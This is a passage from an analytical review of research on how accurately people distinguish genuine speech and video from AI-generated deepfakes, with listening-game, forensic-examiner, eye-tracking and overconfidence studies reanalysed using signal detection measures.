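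### What a telephone line removes

Three musically trained participants in Han's interviews had noticed unusual high frequencies in deepfakes, but an ordinary phone line could remove that cue. A traditional line carries sounds between about 300 and 3,400 hertz (cycles per second), while a young adult can hear up to nearly 20,000. The narrower range removes much of the hiss in "s" and "f", some breath noise, and any metallic edge at high frequencies. Newer "HD voice" calls reach about 7,000 hertz.

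Mobile phones compress speech and suppress background noise. Many stop transmitting sound between phrases and fill the gap with artificial noise, so a faint breath may never reach the listener. A missing breath is therefore poor evidence that a caller's voice is machine-generated.

Intonation survives a phone line because listeners can work out a voice's pitch from its higher overtones even when the line removes the lowest one. Pace, wording, longer pauses and much of the accent also survive. But the surviving cues include melody and speaking style, and Warren's listeners did little better than guessing when they used those to judge synthetic clips. A bad line can also make a genuine caller sound robotic.

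There is little direct evidence on phone-quality sound. The ASVspoof clips had undergone lossy compression, which discards some of the sound to save data, and people still judged 71% correctly. But the three collections also differed in speakers and synthesis methods, so comparing their scores can't show how much compression matters. Bhatti's clips imitated scam calls but had not passed through a phone line. A better test would play the same genuine and synthetic voices both at full quality and over a real call.

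### Can people learn better cues?

Training can make people better at telling real speech from synthetic, or it can just make them answer "synthetic" more often. Warren's listeners could have matched the detectors' 84% hit rate on ASVspoof through that change alone. With the same sensitivity (d′), however, their false alarm rate, the share of real voices they called synthetic, would have roughly doubled from 15% to 31%. Warren and colleagues warn that a bank that trained its staff this way would turn away real customers.

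Hearing a few examples helps slightly. Mai and colleagues played five labelled synthetic clips to about half their participants before the test and gave the others an unrelated task. The examples raised confidence-weighted accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. Among people who judged single clips, the team's threshold-free measure rose from 73.8% to 75.5%, equivalent to an increase in d′ from about 0.90 to 0.98. Replaying clips more often did not help, and people, who received no feedback, did not improve during the test.

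A longer training session in 2026 had a clearer effect on bias than on sensitivity. The *Short-Term Perceptual Training* experiment tested 30 Mandarin speakers before and after they heard about 12 minutes of stories labelled "human" or "AI". Their d′ for telling human speech from all the synthetic speech rose from 0.38 to 0.54, which for an unbiased listener means a rise in accuracy from about 58% to 61%. The 95% interval for the gain in d′ runs from about zero to 0.3. The experiment had no untrained comparison group, so even this small gain could come from practice with the task.

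Listeners' bias clearly shifted from "human" before the training to "AI" afterwards. Two-thirds of the clips in the training and the tests were synthetic, so listeners may simply have learned to expect more synthetic speech. The researchers argue that the accompanying change in brain responses shows that listeners also learned something about the sounds.

Teaching specific features may work better than playing examples. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, a research summary, describes 54 Spanish and Japanese listeners who relied mainly on intonation, rhythm, breathing and laughter, and were 59% accurate. They paid less attention to individual speech sounds. Sun and colleagues argue that some of the weaknesses of synthetic speech are in those details, such as creaky voice or the way people lengthen the end of a phrase.

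Their survey also describes a short course for undergraduates by Bhalli and colleagues (2024), which taught features such as pitch, pauses, audible breaths and the small burst of air in sounds like "p" and "t". Afterwards, students gave fewer "unsure" answers and correctly judged more of the clips they had been unsure about. They could have improved without hearing the differences any better, because a student who guesses instead of answering "unsure" will be right about half the time.

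General security training is even less likely to help. In Bhatti's experiment, participants who had been through cybersecurity awareness programmes got 6.4 of the 16 clips right on average, compared with 6.0 for all participants.

These experiments on labelled examples also tested training under the most favourable conditions, because people practised on the same voices and software used in the test. A real caller may use a system the listener has never heard.

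### Why a taught cue wears out

A cue is useful only if it occurs more often in genuine speech than in machine-generated speech, or the reverse. If a course taught people to reject any voice without audible breaths, and 20% of genuine clips had none, people who followed the rule would wrongly reject those clips.

| Synthesis system | Synthetic clips without breaths (hit rate) | Genuine clips without breaths (false alarm rate) | d′ |
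|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely adds breaths | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Breathes as often as people do | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Adds breaths to nearly every clip | 5% | 20% | −0.8 |

The rule works fairly well for the first system. It is useless for the second, where listeners who follow it still mistake one in five genuine speakers for machines. For the third, listeners would be right more often if they did the opposite of what the rule says.

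Signs that people take as proof of a human speaker, such as breaths and hesitations, are especially unreliable because a forger can add them on purpose. Nobody would want to add a metallic glitch to a fake, so a glitch on a clear recording will remain a reason for suspicion even after systems improve. But fewer fakes will contain one, so the absence of a glitch will become weaker evidence that a voice is genuine.

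## How fast has detection worsened as voice cloning improved?

People tell synthetic speech from genuine speech less well in recent tests than in some older ones, but nobody can yet say how fast the ability is declining. The best evidence comes from a listening game repeated after about four years with new players and clips, and from a test in which the same listeners heard clones from an older and a newer system.

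### The same game in 2021 and 2026

The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC ran the first game online in 2021. Players heard one clip at a time, could replay it as often as they liked, and judged whether it was authentic or fake. The game then showed them the right answer and a software detector's guess. Müller used the same interface for the second game, which ran in 2025 and 2026.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
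|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Judgments | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Speech systems | 13 | 138 |
| Synthetic clips right (hit rate) | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Genuine clips right | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| False alarm rate | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| d′ | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| c | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The last three rows are calculated from the two above them. The calculation treats all the players in a game as one listener, which tends to make d′ too low.

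Players' sensitivity fell by about a quarter between 2021 and 2026, while their response bias, c, hardly moved. Müller concludes instead that people are no worse at hearing the faults in synthetic speech and have grown suspicious of recordings in general. The nearly constant hit rate seems to support this conclusion, but players can keep up their hit rate by answering "fake" more often, even if they find the two kinds of clip harder to tell apart. If the players of 2026 had been as sensitive as those of 2021 and only more suspicious, their false alarm rate of 35.9% would have come with a hit rate of about 80%, rather than the actual 71.2%.

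With a sensitivity (d′) of 0.92 and no bias, players would have correctly identified 67.7% of both genuine and synthetic clips, about five points less than in 2021. Their slight bias towards answering "synthetic" raised accuracy on synthetic clips by 3.5 points and lowered it on genuine clips by 3.6. More than half of the drop in accuracy on genuine speech therefore corresponds to lower sensitivity.

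Müller may still be partly right about suspicion. The midpoint between genuine and synthetic clips, from which c is measured, shifts when synthetic speech becomes more lifelike. Measured from the average genuine clip instead, the threshold dropped from 0.60 to 0.36 standard deviations, so players needed less evidence to call a clip fake. With the old threshold, they would have caught only about 62% of the synthetic clips in 2026. On this reading, players' increased suspicion almost offset the improvement in the fakes, so the hit rate changed little.

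### What else changed between the games

That reading assumes that the genuine clips in both games sounded equally natural, and they may not have. The 2021 clips came from a benchmark for testing detection software, which was built from speech by 107 people recorded under identical conditions, according to *ASVspoof 2019* (2019). The 2026 clips came from LJSpeech, in which one woman reads aloud; In-The-Wild, which contains recordings of public figures; and ASVspoof 5, a newer benchmark. Listeners may be more likely to mistake a compressed interview for a fake than a clean studio recording.

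If the genuine clips sounded odder in 2026, the false alarm rate would rise and the hit rate would stay the same, even if the players and the fakes had not changed. This is close to what happened. Signal detection theory measures how well players distinguished genuine clips from fakes, but it cannot show which kind of clip changed.

The proportion of synthetic clips may explain the change in bias. Müller describes an even chance of hearing a genuine or a synthetic clip, but the published overall accuracy of 68.7% is possible only if about 65% of the judgments concerned synthetic clips. The separate hit rates for newer and older systems imply the same share. Players learn the right answer after every clip, so they could notice that most are synthetic and adjust. A c of −0.10 is a small adjustment to that imbalance, so it need not reflect any distrust that players had beforehand. The proportion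 in the 2021 game can't be calculated because its rates are too close together.

Players in 2026 also had less practice. They averaged 20 rounds, compared with 32 in 2021, partly because Müller included anyone who played at least 5 rounds, while the earlier team required 10. Both groups began at about 67% accuracy. Players in 2021 reached 80% after their first ten rounds, while those in 2026 who got past round 15 reached only 71.0%. Some of the later gain may come from weaker players dropping out, since only 136 people were still playing by round 50.

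Most of the gap between the two games therefore seems to have developed after players received feedback. The most likely reason is that players could learn more from the first game, because its 13 systems and uniform genuine recordings had recurring features, whereas a player in 2026 seldom encountered the same system twice.

Both games also played clips from hard systems more often. The chance of hearing a given system was proportional to 1 − accuracy/(1 + ε), where accuracy is the share of its clips that earlier players had caught and ε is a small constant, 0.03 in 2021. With that value, a system that players caught 55% of the time turned up twelve times as often as one they caught 99% of the time. This made both years' hit rates lower than a plain average over the systems. The rule probably lowered the 2021 figure more, because players caught three of the 13 systems more than 95% of the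 time and so rarely heard them. With even sampling, the hit rate might have fallen by more than 1.7 points.

Finally, the players chose to take part, and because entry was anonymous, some may have played both games. *Speech editions* (2026), the results page for a Lancaster University quiz, offers a partial check on whether listeners themselves have changed, because the quiz uses 401 clips from the same benchmark as the 2021 game. It gives an average of 69.8% for 1,681 responses by July 2026, only three points below the 2021 players' 72.8%, even though the quiz gives no feedback until the end. People's ability to judge these older voices has probably not collapsed. But the page gives only total scores, which could hide a growing distrust of genuine speech.

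*Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller and Choong, 2026) released every judgment from the second game, so other researchers can test several of these explanations. The data include the source of each genuine clip and the round in which the player heard it. If the public has become more suspicious, the false alarm rate should already be high on players' first clips, before any feedback, and in all three collections of genuine clips.

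### Which systems are hardest to detect

Comparisons within the second game avoid most of these problems. Players didn't know which system they might hear next, so the same false alarm rate applies to every system, and a system with a lower hit rate was more convincing.

| Type of system in the 2026 game | Hit rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial services | 61.3% | 0.65 |
| Language models that generate speech | 65.9% | 0.77 |
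| Older sequence-to-sequence designs, such as Tacotron 2 | 75.4% | 1.05 |
| Flow-matching models | 76.8% | 1.09 |
| Systems from the ASVspoof 5 benchmark | 85.9% | 1.44 |

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) explains why newer designs can sound more human. A sentence can be spoken in many ways. Older neural systems learned to produce roughly the average of these, which flattened the intonation and could make the voice muffled or buzzy. Newer "generative" systems learn the whole range and pick one version at random. Speech language models do this by turning sound into a sequence of units and predicting each unit from the ones before, much as a chatbot predicts words. They typically learn from 10,000 to 100,000 hours of recordings, compared with a few tens of hours for a good commercial voice around the year 2000.

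Random choice also makes these systems less predictable. King notes that some of the latest ones make errors that the previous generation did not, partly because their software for interpreting written text is simpler. Such a system might read "Wed 1st" as "wed first". These errors are occasional, though, so a five-second clip may contain none.

Newer designs don't always produce more convincing voices. Players detected speech from flow-matching models, which are also generative, slightly more often than speech from the older designs. King thinks training data limits current systems more than the type of model does, which could also explain why companies with large private collections of speech do best.

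In 2021, players already caught only 50% to 60% of the clips from the two hardest systems, which used Tacotron 2 and WaveNet. Given that year's false alarm rate, d′ was about 0.6 to 0.9, the same range as for commercial services and speech language models in 2026. The best fakes in the two games may therefore have been about equally convincing. The clearer change is that more systems now reach that level. In the second game, 65 of the 138 systems belonged to the two hardest groups.

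Software also did worse on the speech language models. Müller's detector was right 83.7% of the time on them, compared with 94.5% overall. The overall figure is almost the same as the 95.5% reported for 2021, but the two games used different detectors, so this doesn't mean that synthetic speech still has as many faults. A simple detector in the 2021 study reached 95% by exploiting the silences in the benchmark's recordings. When the researchers removed the silences at the start and end of each clip, a more advanced detector did about as well as the players.

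### The same listeners with an older and a newer system

*Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) tested the same listeners on an older and a newer cloning system, so the comparison was not affected by differences between groups of listeners. The listeners were two of the three forensic voice examiners who routinely compared speakers for Czech criminal cases at the time. The researchers cloned nine English-speaking and four Czech public figures with YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022, and with the first version of ElevenLabs' commercial service, from 2024. They gave each system about three minutes of each person's speech.

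Each recording had four sentences, which were all genuine, all synthetic, or three genuine and one synthetic. The examiners listened through headphones, without their usual tools or a reference recording, and judged each sentence.

| Synthetic sentences the examiners caught | YourTTS (2022) | ElevenLabs (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| English, fully synthetic recordings | 94% (68 of 72) | 65% (47 of 72) |
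| English, one synthetic sentence | 94% (17 of 18) | 39% (7 of 18) |
| Czech, fully synthetic recordings | 84% (27 of 32) | 63% (20 of 32) |
| Czech, one synthetic sentence | 100% (8 of 8) | 63% (5 of 8) |

The examiners work in Czech, and their detection worsened similarly in both languages, so they probably did not miss the English clones merely because English is their second language.

In a companion study, *Tracking the trend in how speech synthesizers deceive people*, Šalko and colleagues (2026) played the same English recordings to 82 lay listeners. Malinka and colleagues compare the two groups by F1 score, which combines the hit rate with precision (the share of items called synthetic that really are).

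F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

On fully synthetic recordings, the lay listeners' F1 score (1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 with YourTTS to 0.48 with ElevenLabs, and the examiners' fell from 0.97 to 0.79.

These F1 scores contain less information than usual because a fully synthetic recording has no genuine sentences to raise a false alarm about, so precision is always 1. With precision at 1, the examiners' hit rates produce their F1 scores exactly. If the companion study scored its lay listeners the same way, they caught about 85% of the YourTTS sentences and 32% of the ElevenLabs ones. They clearly missed far more of the newer clones, but nobody can calculate their d′ without their false alarm rate.

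The examiners' false alarm rate can be worked out from the English recordings with one synthetic sentence. Their F1 scores were 0.68 for YourTTS and 0.35 for ElevenLabs, which together with the hit rates imply 15 false alarms on 54 genuine sentences in each case, or 28%. With that false alarm rate, d′ on the fully synthetic recordings fell from about 2.2 for YourTTS to 1.0 for ElevenLabs. The examiners therefore found the ElevenLabs clones harder to tell from genuine speech, rather than just becoming more trusting.

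Lay listeners scored higher than the examiners on recordings containing one sentence generated by YourTTS (F1 of 0.90 versus 0.68). The examiners' only large advantage was on fully synthetic ElevenLabs recordings.

The Czech results also show how much a combined figure for two people can hide.

| Czech sentences right, out of 16 | Examiner A | Examiner B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recordings | 16 | 5 |
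| YourTTS, fully synthetic | 13 | 14 |
| ElevenLabs, fully synthetic | 4 | 16 |

After the usual correction for perfect scores, Examiners A and B were about equally good at telling ElevenLabs clones from genuine recordings (d′ of about 1.3 and 1.4) but had opposite biases (c of +1.3 and −1.2). A accepted most of the clones as genuine, while B rejected most of the genuine speech. The fall from 84% to 63% in Czech came entirely from A, since B caught slightly more of the ElevenLabs sentences than of the YourTTS ones. None of the examiners' 46 errors in Czech were made with high certainty.

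### Why a speaker comparison can miss a clone

Examiner A then re-examined the 20 Czech recordings with the tools used in real cases. The software compared each one with a separate genuine recording of the same public figure and gave a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 30 means that the evidence is 30 times as probable if the two recordings come from the same speaker as it is if they come from different speakers. A ratio below 1 supports different speakers.

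The ratio measures whose voice the recording resembles. It doesn't measure whether a human spoke, because neither of the possibilities it compares is that a machine made the recording. A good clone reproduces the features that the software compares, so it gets a high ratio.

The four genuine recordings had ratios from 3.1 to 388. All four fully synthetic YourTTS recordings had ratios below 1, and the examiner flagged each as possibly synthetic. Two of the four ElevenLabs recordings had ratios of 32.7 and 14.9, well within the genuine range. The examiner flagged neither, despite instructions to consider synthesis, even though the first had an average pitch of about 114 hertz, compared with 88 in the reference.

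The ratio happened to work as a detector for YourTTS because the clones were poor likenesses. It stops working as likeness improves, even if listeners remain just as good at recognizing machine-made speech.

The software can also miss a single fake sentence in an otherwise genuine recording, because it calculates one ratio for the whole recording. All four Czech recordings with one ElevenLabs sentence had ratios within the genuine range, and the examiner flagged only one of them. The examiner sometimes caught such recordings by listening. One with a YourTTS sentence had a ratio of 215, but the examiner flagged it after hearing a fault between 13 and 17 seconds.

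Malinka and colleagues recommend that a laboratory test a recording's origin separately, using software it has validated on similar recordings, and report the result as "inconclusive" if it can't do that. Their study has only two examiners and one set of casework results, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

### Why there is no yearly rate of decline

In the listening games, d′ fell by 0.29 over roughly four years, or about 0.07 a year. For the examiners, it fell by about 1.2 between systems released two years apart, or about 0.6 a year, more than eight times as fast. Neither figure is a general rate of decline. The first mixes many systems, good and bad. The second compares one open-source research system with one leading commercial service, so it reflects the difference between those products as well as two years of progress.

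Comparing results from separate experiments works no better. Yang and colleagues' review of voices as biometric evidence lists two studies with scores of 73% and a later one with about 60%. These scores do not establish a decline, because Warren's 73% is average accuracy, while the 73% from Mai and colleagues and Barrington's 60% are hit rates, and the three studies used very different sets of voices.

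Other experiments ask listeners to pick the real recording from a pair. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a study of the speech system Qwen3-TTS, three listeners heard a real recording and its clone and tried to pick the real one. They sometimes relied on background voices or the beeps of an air traffic control radio, which occurred only in the real recordings, so their score depends partly on background sound.

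Listeners also judge a voice by comparison with the others in the test. For this reason, King says that naturalness ratings from separate tests should never be compared. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) reports that a 2011 system did well in a broad test but came last among the synthetic voices when listeners heard it only with other high-quality voices. This seems to affect detection too, since Lavan's listeners trusted the same human recordings less when the synthetic voices around them were better.

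Even a single test of old and new systems does not show a smooth trend. Cooper and Yamagishi (*How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, 2021) had 304 people rate 187 systems and human voices, mostly from annual competitions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The best text-to-speech system scored 3.63 for 2008, 4.27 for 2010 and 3.63 for 2016. Systems from different competitions were trained on different speakers, and listeners like some voices better than others. When the researchers allowed for this by comparing each system with human speech from the same year, the gap between the two narrowed over time, apart from an unusually good system in 2010.

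### What a repeated test would need

A useful test would separate changes in listeners from changes in voice systems. To track listeners, researchers could play the same genuine and synthetic clips to new people every year. If the false alarm rate rose, listeners would have become more suspicious, and if d′ fell, they would have become worse at telling the clips apart. Researchers would have to keep the clips private so that people couldn't learn the answers and companies couldn't train on the clips.

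To track the systems, the researchers would clone the same speakers each year with current software, using the same sentences and recording conditions. They would need a fixed rule for choosing products, such as the five most widely used services, and a record of each version. Speech competitions have similarly included the same benchmark systems in successive years since 2008. Cooper and Yamagishi also found that people still ranked old voices in nearly the same order years later, although the scores had shifted.

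Some listeners should hear the old and new clones together to allow a direct comparison. Others should hear only the new ones, because obvious old fakes could make the new ones seem more human. Everyone should hear equal numbers of genuine and synthetic clips, without feedback or extra clips from the hardest systems, so that d′ and c can be compared across years.

Such a test would need about 320 new listeners a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.1 in d′ on a fixed set of clips, if each person heard 40 clips and d′ varied as much as in Ivory's experiment. Conclusions about voice cloning in general would also require many speakers and systems, because a few unusually good or bad clones can shift the average no matter how many people hear them.

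## How well do viewers recognise generated video?

In three recent tests with short clips from current video generators, viewers were right 60% to 66% of the time. Results for altered footage of real people vary much more, and many are based on fakes that are several years old.

### Altered footage of real people

Face swaps and lip-syncing let someone pose as a particular person, as in the Hong Kong theft in which an employee joined a video call with deepfaked colleagues. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviews 40 studies from a search that ended in December 2023. Accuracy varied widely, and the studies measured it so differently that they are hard to compare. People did better than software in some studies and worse in others. Attempts to improve people's detection had mixed results.

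Much of the variation comes from the quality of the fakes. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier video experiments with accuracy between 58% and 89%. In one by Korshunov and Marcel, viewers identified 71% of the "easy" deepfakes and 25% of the "very difficult" ones. The paper describes the 25% result as below chance, but that figure covers only fake clips. Performance would be below chance only if viewers also called more than 25% of genuine clips fake.

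In 2022, Groh, Epstein and colleagues found that people and a software detector were similarly accurate, although some of the videos showed well-known politicians. Mai and colleagues report that the average of many viewers' answers to each clip also matched the software's accuracy.

Viewers still do fairly well with public figures. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) showed 195 people aged 21 to 40 two genuine videos and two deepfakes each, all with sound. The deepfakes came from YouTube and similar sources and included face swaps and lip-synced clips. Viewers correctly identified 72% of the deepfakes and 79% of the genuine videos, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. They were equally confident about both kinds of video. The collection included only ten deepfakes, and some may have been much cruder than a careful forger's work.

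### People against software

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested people and software on the same material. In one experiment, 2,203 students rated 200 still faces, half of them synthetic. In another, 1,901 students rated 70 ten-second videos of strangers talking, half of them face-swapped. The table compares the students with the better of two software detectors in each experiment.

| | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called fake | Accuracy | d′ |
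|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, still faces | 31% | 33% | 49% | −0.1 |
| Software, still faces | 97% | 3% | 97% | 3.8 |
| People, video | 50% | 25% | 63% | 0.7 |
| Software, video | 83% | 86% | 49% | −0.1 |

The d′ values are calculated from the group rates. People did better on video than the software, and the researchers suggest that movement gives people clues that software uses less well. Team member Natalie Ebner says in Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* that the researchers are still investigating what people notice.

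The software's failure may have little to do with movement. The face detector was designed to find traces left by the kind of generator that made these faces. The video detectors, by contrast, had never been trained on the collection the clips came from, because the team excluded any that had. On this unfamiliar material, the better video detector labelled nearly every clip fake. The experiment shows that people can do better than a poorly matched detector. It is weak evidence of how people compare with current software, or of how well they would spot current face swaps, since the videos came from a collection published in 2020.

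Students who scored higher for analytical thinking, were in a less positive mood or were more comfortable with technology did slightly better on the videos. Each of these factors explained only about 1% or less of the variation in students' performance, so none would be much use for predicting who is good at spotting generated video.

### Scenes generated from scratch

Xue and colleagues tested 973 US adults in November 2025 on silent clips, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants correctly identified 61.5% of the generated clips and 63.5% of the genuine ones, or 62.5% overall. Their average sensitivity (d′) was 0.66, and they had almost no bias towards either answer (c of +0.02). They did worse on environmental scenes (58%) than on health (64%) or entertainment (66%).

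These figures depend on which clips the researchers chose. They kept some generated videos with small physical errors so that difficulty would vary, and accuracy on the chosen clips ranged from 25% to 88% in the pilot test. A different selection could easily have moved the average by several points.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, compared three ways of using AI to make video. Each of the 87 viewers judged 18 synthetic and 18 genuine clips without sound, and could replay them as often as they liked. Overall accuracy was 60%.

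| Kind of clip | Software | Called AI-generated | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still image turned into video | LTX Video | 79% | 1.2 |
| Real footage with generated surroundings | Wan VACE | 49% | 0.3 |
| Whole scene generated from text | Veo 3 | 43% | 0.2 |
| Genuine footage | – | 36% | – |

The d′ values are again calculated from the group rates. Viewers could barely tell the Veo 3 clips from genuine footage, but they recognised most of the animated stills. Each method used different software and only six clips, so the animated stills may have been easier to recognise because LTX Video was a weaker product rather than because animating a still is a weaker method.

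Viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues were slightly more likely to call a clip genuine than AI-generated. They called about 57% of the synthetic clips and 36% of the genuine ones AI-generated, which is less than half of all clips and gives a c of about +0.1. Sarfraz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that viewers were generally biased towards assuming that clips were synthetic. That is true only of the genuine nature footage, 52% of which viewers mistook for AI.

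Small alterations to a video can be as hard to see as a well-made scene that is entirely generated. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people judged 20 clips each and were right 75.3% of the time, better than any detector tested. They easily spotted videos with an obvious change of visual style. They had more trouble with videos in which software had filled in part of the picture or added frames between real ones, and with scenes generated by Veo 2, which moved more coherently. The average was therefore high partly because some of the fakes were easy.

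### Three kinds of overconfidence

Xue and colleagues measured three of the ways people may overrate their ability to spot fakes. Before the test, participants predicted how many clips they would judge correctly and where they would rank among 100 American adults. After each clip, they said how certain they were of their answer.

| Kind of overconfidence | Participants' own estimate | Actual result | Difference |
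|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation: expecting too high a score | 61.9% correct | 62.5% correct | −0.6 points |
| Overplacement: ranking oneself too high | 63rd percentile | 50th percentile | +12.8 points |
| Overprecision: being too sure of each answer | 63.7% certain | 62.5% correct | +1.2 points |

Only overplacement was clearly different from zero. On average, participants judged their own accuracy realistically but underestimated everyone else's. In the same month, a Verasight survey, *AI-generated video detection inspires confidence in seven-in-ten Americans*, found that 71% of 1,000 US adults were at least somewhat confident that they could recognise AI-generated video. The survey didn't test whether they could, so it can't show whether they were overconfident.

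The averages conceal large errors in both directions. The lowest-scoring quarter of Xue's participants got 45% right after predicting 59%, while the highest-scoring quarter got 82% right after predicting 64%. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overrate themselves most. But much of the pattern is probably due to luck, since even someone who knew their own ability perfectly would look overconfident after an unlucky test. With only 18 clips, if everyone had the same skill, chance alone would leave the bottom quarter with about 48% and the top quarter with about 77%.

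Participants also rated how likely they would be to share each clip with family or friends, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 2.4. The researchers found that all three kinds of overconfidence were associated with greater willingness to share when analysed separately, but only overprecision remained so when they were analysed together. Participants whose overprecision was one standard deviation higher gave sharing ratings about 0.33 points higher.

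Greater overprecision was associated with more willingness to share clips that participants thought were genuine and less willingness to share those they thought were AI-generated. The first pattern is more worrying, since someone who is wrongly certain that a generated flood or wildfire is real may pass it on as news.

These results don't show that excessive certainty causes sharing. Participants gave their judgment, certainty and sharing rating for each clip together, so one answer could have influenced another. The three measures also overlap, because each subtracts a person's actual performance from their estimate of it, which makes it hard to separate their effects. And people may knowingly share an AI-generated clip because it is funny.

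Older participants, frequent users of AI tools and people who rated their own AI literacy highly were more overconfident on all three measures. The last two groups did score better than others, but not by enough to match their higher confidence.

### What viewers look for

Chen and Goh asked viewers to tick the cues that had influenced them each time they judged a video of a public figure. The paper includes a table that supposedly gives viewers' accuracy with each cue, but each of its 18 accuracy figures equals the share of videos for which viewers ticked that cue. The table therefore shows how often viewers said they used each cue, but not whether it helped them judge correctly.

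| Cue | Ticked for deepfakes | Ticked for genuine videos |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance, such as odd facial features | 84% | 78% |
| Voice | 69% | 81% |
| Intuition | 70% | 59% |
| Knowledge of the person or event | 61% | 62% |
| Surroundings | 58% | 55% |
| Quality of the video production | 48% | 41% |

Viewers seem to have cited the picture when they judged a video fake and the voice when they judged it real. Those who ticked only visual cues answered "fake" for 13 of 14 videos. Those who ticked sound and knowledge cues but no visual ones answered "fake" for only 9 of 35. Some viewers may have made up their minds first and found reasons afterwards, especially since they chose the cues from a list they were given.

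Eye-tracking studies record where people look while they watch a video. Earlier studies of face-swapped video found that viewers concentrated on the mouth, which often moved unnaturally during speech. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, studied generated clips with no people in them. Their 40 participants first watched five-second clips in order to describe them, then judged whether other clips were AI-generated. Veo 3.1 made each generated clip from a text description and a frame of real footage.

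Participants judged 66.4% of the clips correctly, scoring 70.8% on films of physics experiments and 62.0% on professional stock footage. They recognised about 64% of the Veo clips as generated, while Sarfraz's viewers recognised 79% of the animated stills. Fakes that start from a real image are therefore not always that easy to spot, which supports the idea that LTX Video was less convincing.

When participants watched normally, an obvious event could draw their eyes away from a mistake. In one clip, they mostly watched a balloon burst while the single stick on the apparatus beside it became two. Participants who were looking for signs of AI paid more attention to the stick. In another clip, an orange ball rolled quickly across the scene while a tennis ball slowly turned from green to brown. Participants who thought the clip was real had looked more at other parts of the picture.

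Twenty-five participants said they looked for things that broke the laws of physics or changed when they should have stayed the same. The other 15 said they went by a general impression, such as artificial textures or a scene that looked too perfect. The first group looked at more places than the second, but their eyes made shorter jumps between them.

A scene that looks too perfect is probably weak evidence of AI, because professional camera crews try to make real scenes look perfect too. Physical errors are stronger evidence. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Sora 2 clip in which a tomato kept its shape after someone sliced it, and another in which a knife cut into a hand. But viewers have to notice such errors, and a short clip may contain none.

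Watching a clip again seems to help. In a later experiment in *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 40 people watched five-second physics scenes twice and were right 78.4% of the time, about eight points better than participants in the first experiment did on physics scenes. The people and some of the scenes were different, so the second viewing may not explain the whole gain.

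On the first viewing, people mostly looked where a computer model predicted the picture would attract attention. On the second, their gaze strayed further from those places. In a clip of a dispenser pouring grapefruit juice, viewers first watched the stream, then looked more at the level of the liquid, which did not change as it should have.

The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether generated video changes how viewers' eyes move. In the first, eye movements depended more on whether participants believed a clip was real than on whether it was. For instance, their eyes stopped in more places on generated clips that they took for real. In the later experiment, viewers' eyes moved less widely over generated clips than over genuine ones and returned more often to the same places. But those viewers were right nearly four times out of five, so sorting the clips by what they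 believed gave almost the same results as sorting them by what was true. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of belief from the effect of the video being generated.

### Does sound expose a generated clip or cover for it?

Groh's and Cooke's teams found that viewers were better at telling real video from fake when it had sound, but both teams used fakes made with older methods. Sora 2 and Veo 3 can generate sound together with the picture, so their videos can contain errors in either.

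Video generators often fail to synchronise sound with the picture. In *Omni-Judge* (2026), people scored Sora 2 and Veo 3 at about 4.0 for how well the sound suited the picture, but at only 3.4 and 3.6 respectively for synchronisation. One Sora 2 clip had speech without matching lip movements, and a Veo 3 clip had typing sounds while the hands stayed still. Xue and colleagues muted their clips partly because such mismatches were often obvious, so their participants would probably have caught more of the fakes with the sound on.

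*Omni-Judge* found that Sora 2 sometimes added a narrator and that Veo 3 often added background music. Viewers can't check the timing of either, because neither has to match anyone's lips or hands. Such sound may even make a clip more believable, as genuine sound seems to have done for the synthetic pictures in Cooke's study. A forger can also replace a badly synchronised soundtrack with music.

Wang and colleagues tested ten people on genuine and recent generated ASMR videos, in which close-up sounds such as tapping, cutting and whispering are meant to produce a pleasant tingling feeling. Poor timing is hard to hide in such videos. The participants heard sound whenever it was available, and were reportedly right 81% of the time in the test with Veo 3.1's fast version. This figure is inconsistent with the paper's F1 score of 0.64, because if half the clips were fake, as the researchers describe,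 81% accuracy would require an F1 of at least 0.77.

The same project had AI models, but not people, judge clips with and without sound. Sound raised the models' accuracy on clips from Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 by about five points on average. Some of Sora 2's soundtracks contained human speech where a viewer would expect the sound of the action, a mistake that people should also notice easily.

Sound from these generators therefore probably exposes fakes more often than it hides them, at least when the clip shows someone speaking or handling objects. A direct test would show one group the clips with their original sound, another the same clips with music, and a third the clips in silence. It would also need real clips treated in the same three ways, because music could change how readily people believe real footage too.

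## Do people notice a machine when nobody has warned them?

Most experiments tell participants that fakes are present, but phone calls and emails come without that warning. When Groh and colleagues did not ask participants about authenticity, they voiced suspicion of fewer than a third of deepfake videos and about one in eight synthetic sound clips. In written conversation, even people who know that a machine is present often mistake it for the human. Speech systems have been much easier to detect, but researchers have tested them mainly with recordings and hardly at all in live calls.

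### Asking only what comes to mind

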